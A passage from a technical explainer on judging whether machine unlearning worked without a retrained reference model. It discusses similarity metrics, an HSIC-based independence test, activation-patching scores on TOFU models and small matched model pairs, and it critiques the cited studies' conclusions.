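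The highest values came from a ResNet-18 trained to classify gender from 4,324 photographs of 158 people's faces. The forget set contained every photograph of certain people. When it made up 1 per cent of the data, M4 was 0.94 before unlearning, 0.91 after gradient ascent, 0.87 after fine-tuning, 0.65 after NegGrad+ and 0.24 after SCRUB.

Cosma and Finke take the initial M4 of 0.94 as evidence that the network had memorised identities, but memorising identities would be expected to lower M4. A forgotten photograph's nearest retained neighbour must show a different person, while most retained photographs can match another picture of the same person. If the network grouped photographs by identity, the forgotten ones should have less similar neighbours, and M4 should be below 0.5. The high value may only mean that these faces were typical of their gender category. A retrained model would show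 whether training on them affected it.

### Does the forget set look like unseen data?

Another approach is to compare the forget set with data known to be inside or outside the model's training set. In *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that training examples jointly shape the weights, so their activations should depend on one another in a way that unseen examples' activations do not. They measure this dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which CKA rescales to lie between 0 and 1.

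1. Take a subset of the forget set, such as 1,000 pictures, and split it into two halves.
2. Pair the pictures in one half with those in the other at random, and compute the HSIC between the two halves' activations. Repeat this for 200 random pairings.
3. Do the same for a subset of the retain set and a subset of new pictures.
4. Judge the forget subset "unseen" if its 200 values are distributed more like those of the new pictures than those of the retained ones.

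The test worked well for some networks and poorly for others when applied to retrained models, where the right answer is known. With 10 per cent of CIFAR-10 removed and subsets of 1,000 images, its F1 score (1 is perfect) was 0.95 for ResNet-18 but 0.66 for a simpler convolutional network. It also worked better late in training, when a model fits its training data more closely than new data.

Zhang and colleagues then tested 100 forget subsets in each of several unlearned ResNet-18 models. Unroll approximately reverses the forget set's training updates.

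| Model | Forget accuracy | Subsets judged unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 93.3% | 94.0% |
| Random labels | 98.6% | 83.2% |
| SalUn | 98.5% | 51.8% |
| Unroll | 99.2% | 4.4% |

Unroll's forget accuracy was six points above the retrained model's, which already showed that the two models differed. Zhang and colleagues conclude that their test exposed a failure that the usual measures miss, because a membership inference attack had the same success rate on both models. The model trained on random labels has almost the same excess accuracy as Unroll, yet the new test classifies most of its forget subsets as unseen.

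The explanation in terms of dependence is also doubtful. The pairing in step 2 is random, so it cannot preserve any link between particular pictures. If K and L are the centred similarity tables for the two halves, with n pictures in each half, the average HSIC over all random pairings is

tr(K) · tr(L) / (n − 1)³

where tr is the sum of a table's diagonal entries. Each of these sums depends only on how spread out one half's activations are. The test therefore seems to detect that trained and unseen pictures spread out differently. This can still be a useful sign of training, but damage that changes the spread could have the same effect as forgetting. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that general forgetting or drift may affect their results.

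The test is also unsuitable for many unlearning requests because it requires hundreds of forgotten examples, as well as retained and new examples that resemble them in content. These requirements are easy to meet for a random sample of CIFAR-10 but harder for one person's records.

### Patching without a retain model

Lee and colleagues' patching score uses a retain model only to set its scale. Without one, a developer can still put the unlearned model's activations into the original model and average the drop in the log-probability of the forgotten facts over all layers and questions. For 150 unlearned TOFU models, Lee and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.994 between this average and the full score, and 96.7 per cent of the models were within ten places of their rank under the full score.

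This close agreement is expected, because both scores use the same drops and the retain model's values are the same for all 150 models. The agreement shows that a developer can rank unlearning methods on one forget set without a retain model. The evidence that the ranking reflects knowledge still comes from the experiments with models known to have seen or not seen the facts.

Judging whether any of the methods is good enough is harder without a retain model. Suppose the drops at three layers are 0.01, 0.10 and 0.90, an average of 0.34. The facts may be gone if a retain model would also average 0.34, but a good deal probably remains if it would average 0.67. The average also has no upper limit, so severe damage can raise it well above a retain model's average.

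### Small matched pairs

Developers who can't retrain a large model can train pairs of small models, one with the chosen data and one without. They can then unlearn the data from the first model and compare the result with the second. *Position* recommends using the strongest reasonable proxy when retraining is infeasible, and stating explicitly what it is. Comparing small models can show how well an unlearning method works, but it cannot verify that a particular large model has forgotten a particular record.

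Lee and colleagues' partly exposed TOFU models provide some evidence that measurements carry over between model sizes. Models trained without data on half of the forgotten authors had patching scores close to 0.5 whether they had 1, 3 or 8 billion parameters, so the score means nearly the same thing at all three sizes. Scores declined slightly with size, which Lee and colleagues attribute to larger models' activations changing less when a small part of the data is missing. But these models had not been through unlearning, and they learned about the authors in fine-tuning. The result therefore does not show that an unlearning method that works on a small model will work on a large one, or that it can remove knowledge acquired in pretraining.

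The same unlearning method can affect two networks in opposite ways. In Cosma and Finke's CIFAR-100 experiments, SCRUB raised M4 from 0.49 to 0.59 in a three-layer network but lowered it from 0.49 to 0.11 in ResNet-18. The networks differ in design as well as size, so a small model used as a stand-in for a large one should at least share its architecture. Yong and colleagues' results were more consistent between ResNet-18 and the larger ResNet-50. Both showed a mismatch with retraining, although in ResNet-50 it was more concentrated along the direction in which retraining moves the activations.

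For results to carry over to the large model, the small model must also have memorised the chosen data about as strongly. If it barely learned a document that the large model can reproduce, removing the document will look too easy. The training stages should come in the same order, since order affects unlearning. The unlearning settings need to be comparable, because a learning rate that does little damage to one model may ruin another. Results should be expressed as a share of the gap between the original and retrained models, because raw similarities and distances depend on the network.

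One pair of original and unlearned models is not enough to evaluate an unlearning method. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) found that, when whole classes were removed from ResNet-18, most methods' results varied more with the seed used to train the original model than with the seed used for unlearning. Repeating unlearning many times on one original model would therefore miss much of the variation.

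Researchers could test whether the results carry over to larger models by training pairs at several small sizes, predicting the result for a larger pair, and checking the prediction. They could use the *Deep Ignorance* models to run this check for dangerous biology. If predictions from smaller pairs failed there, developers would have little reason to trust them for a much larger model.
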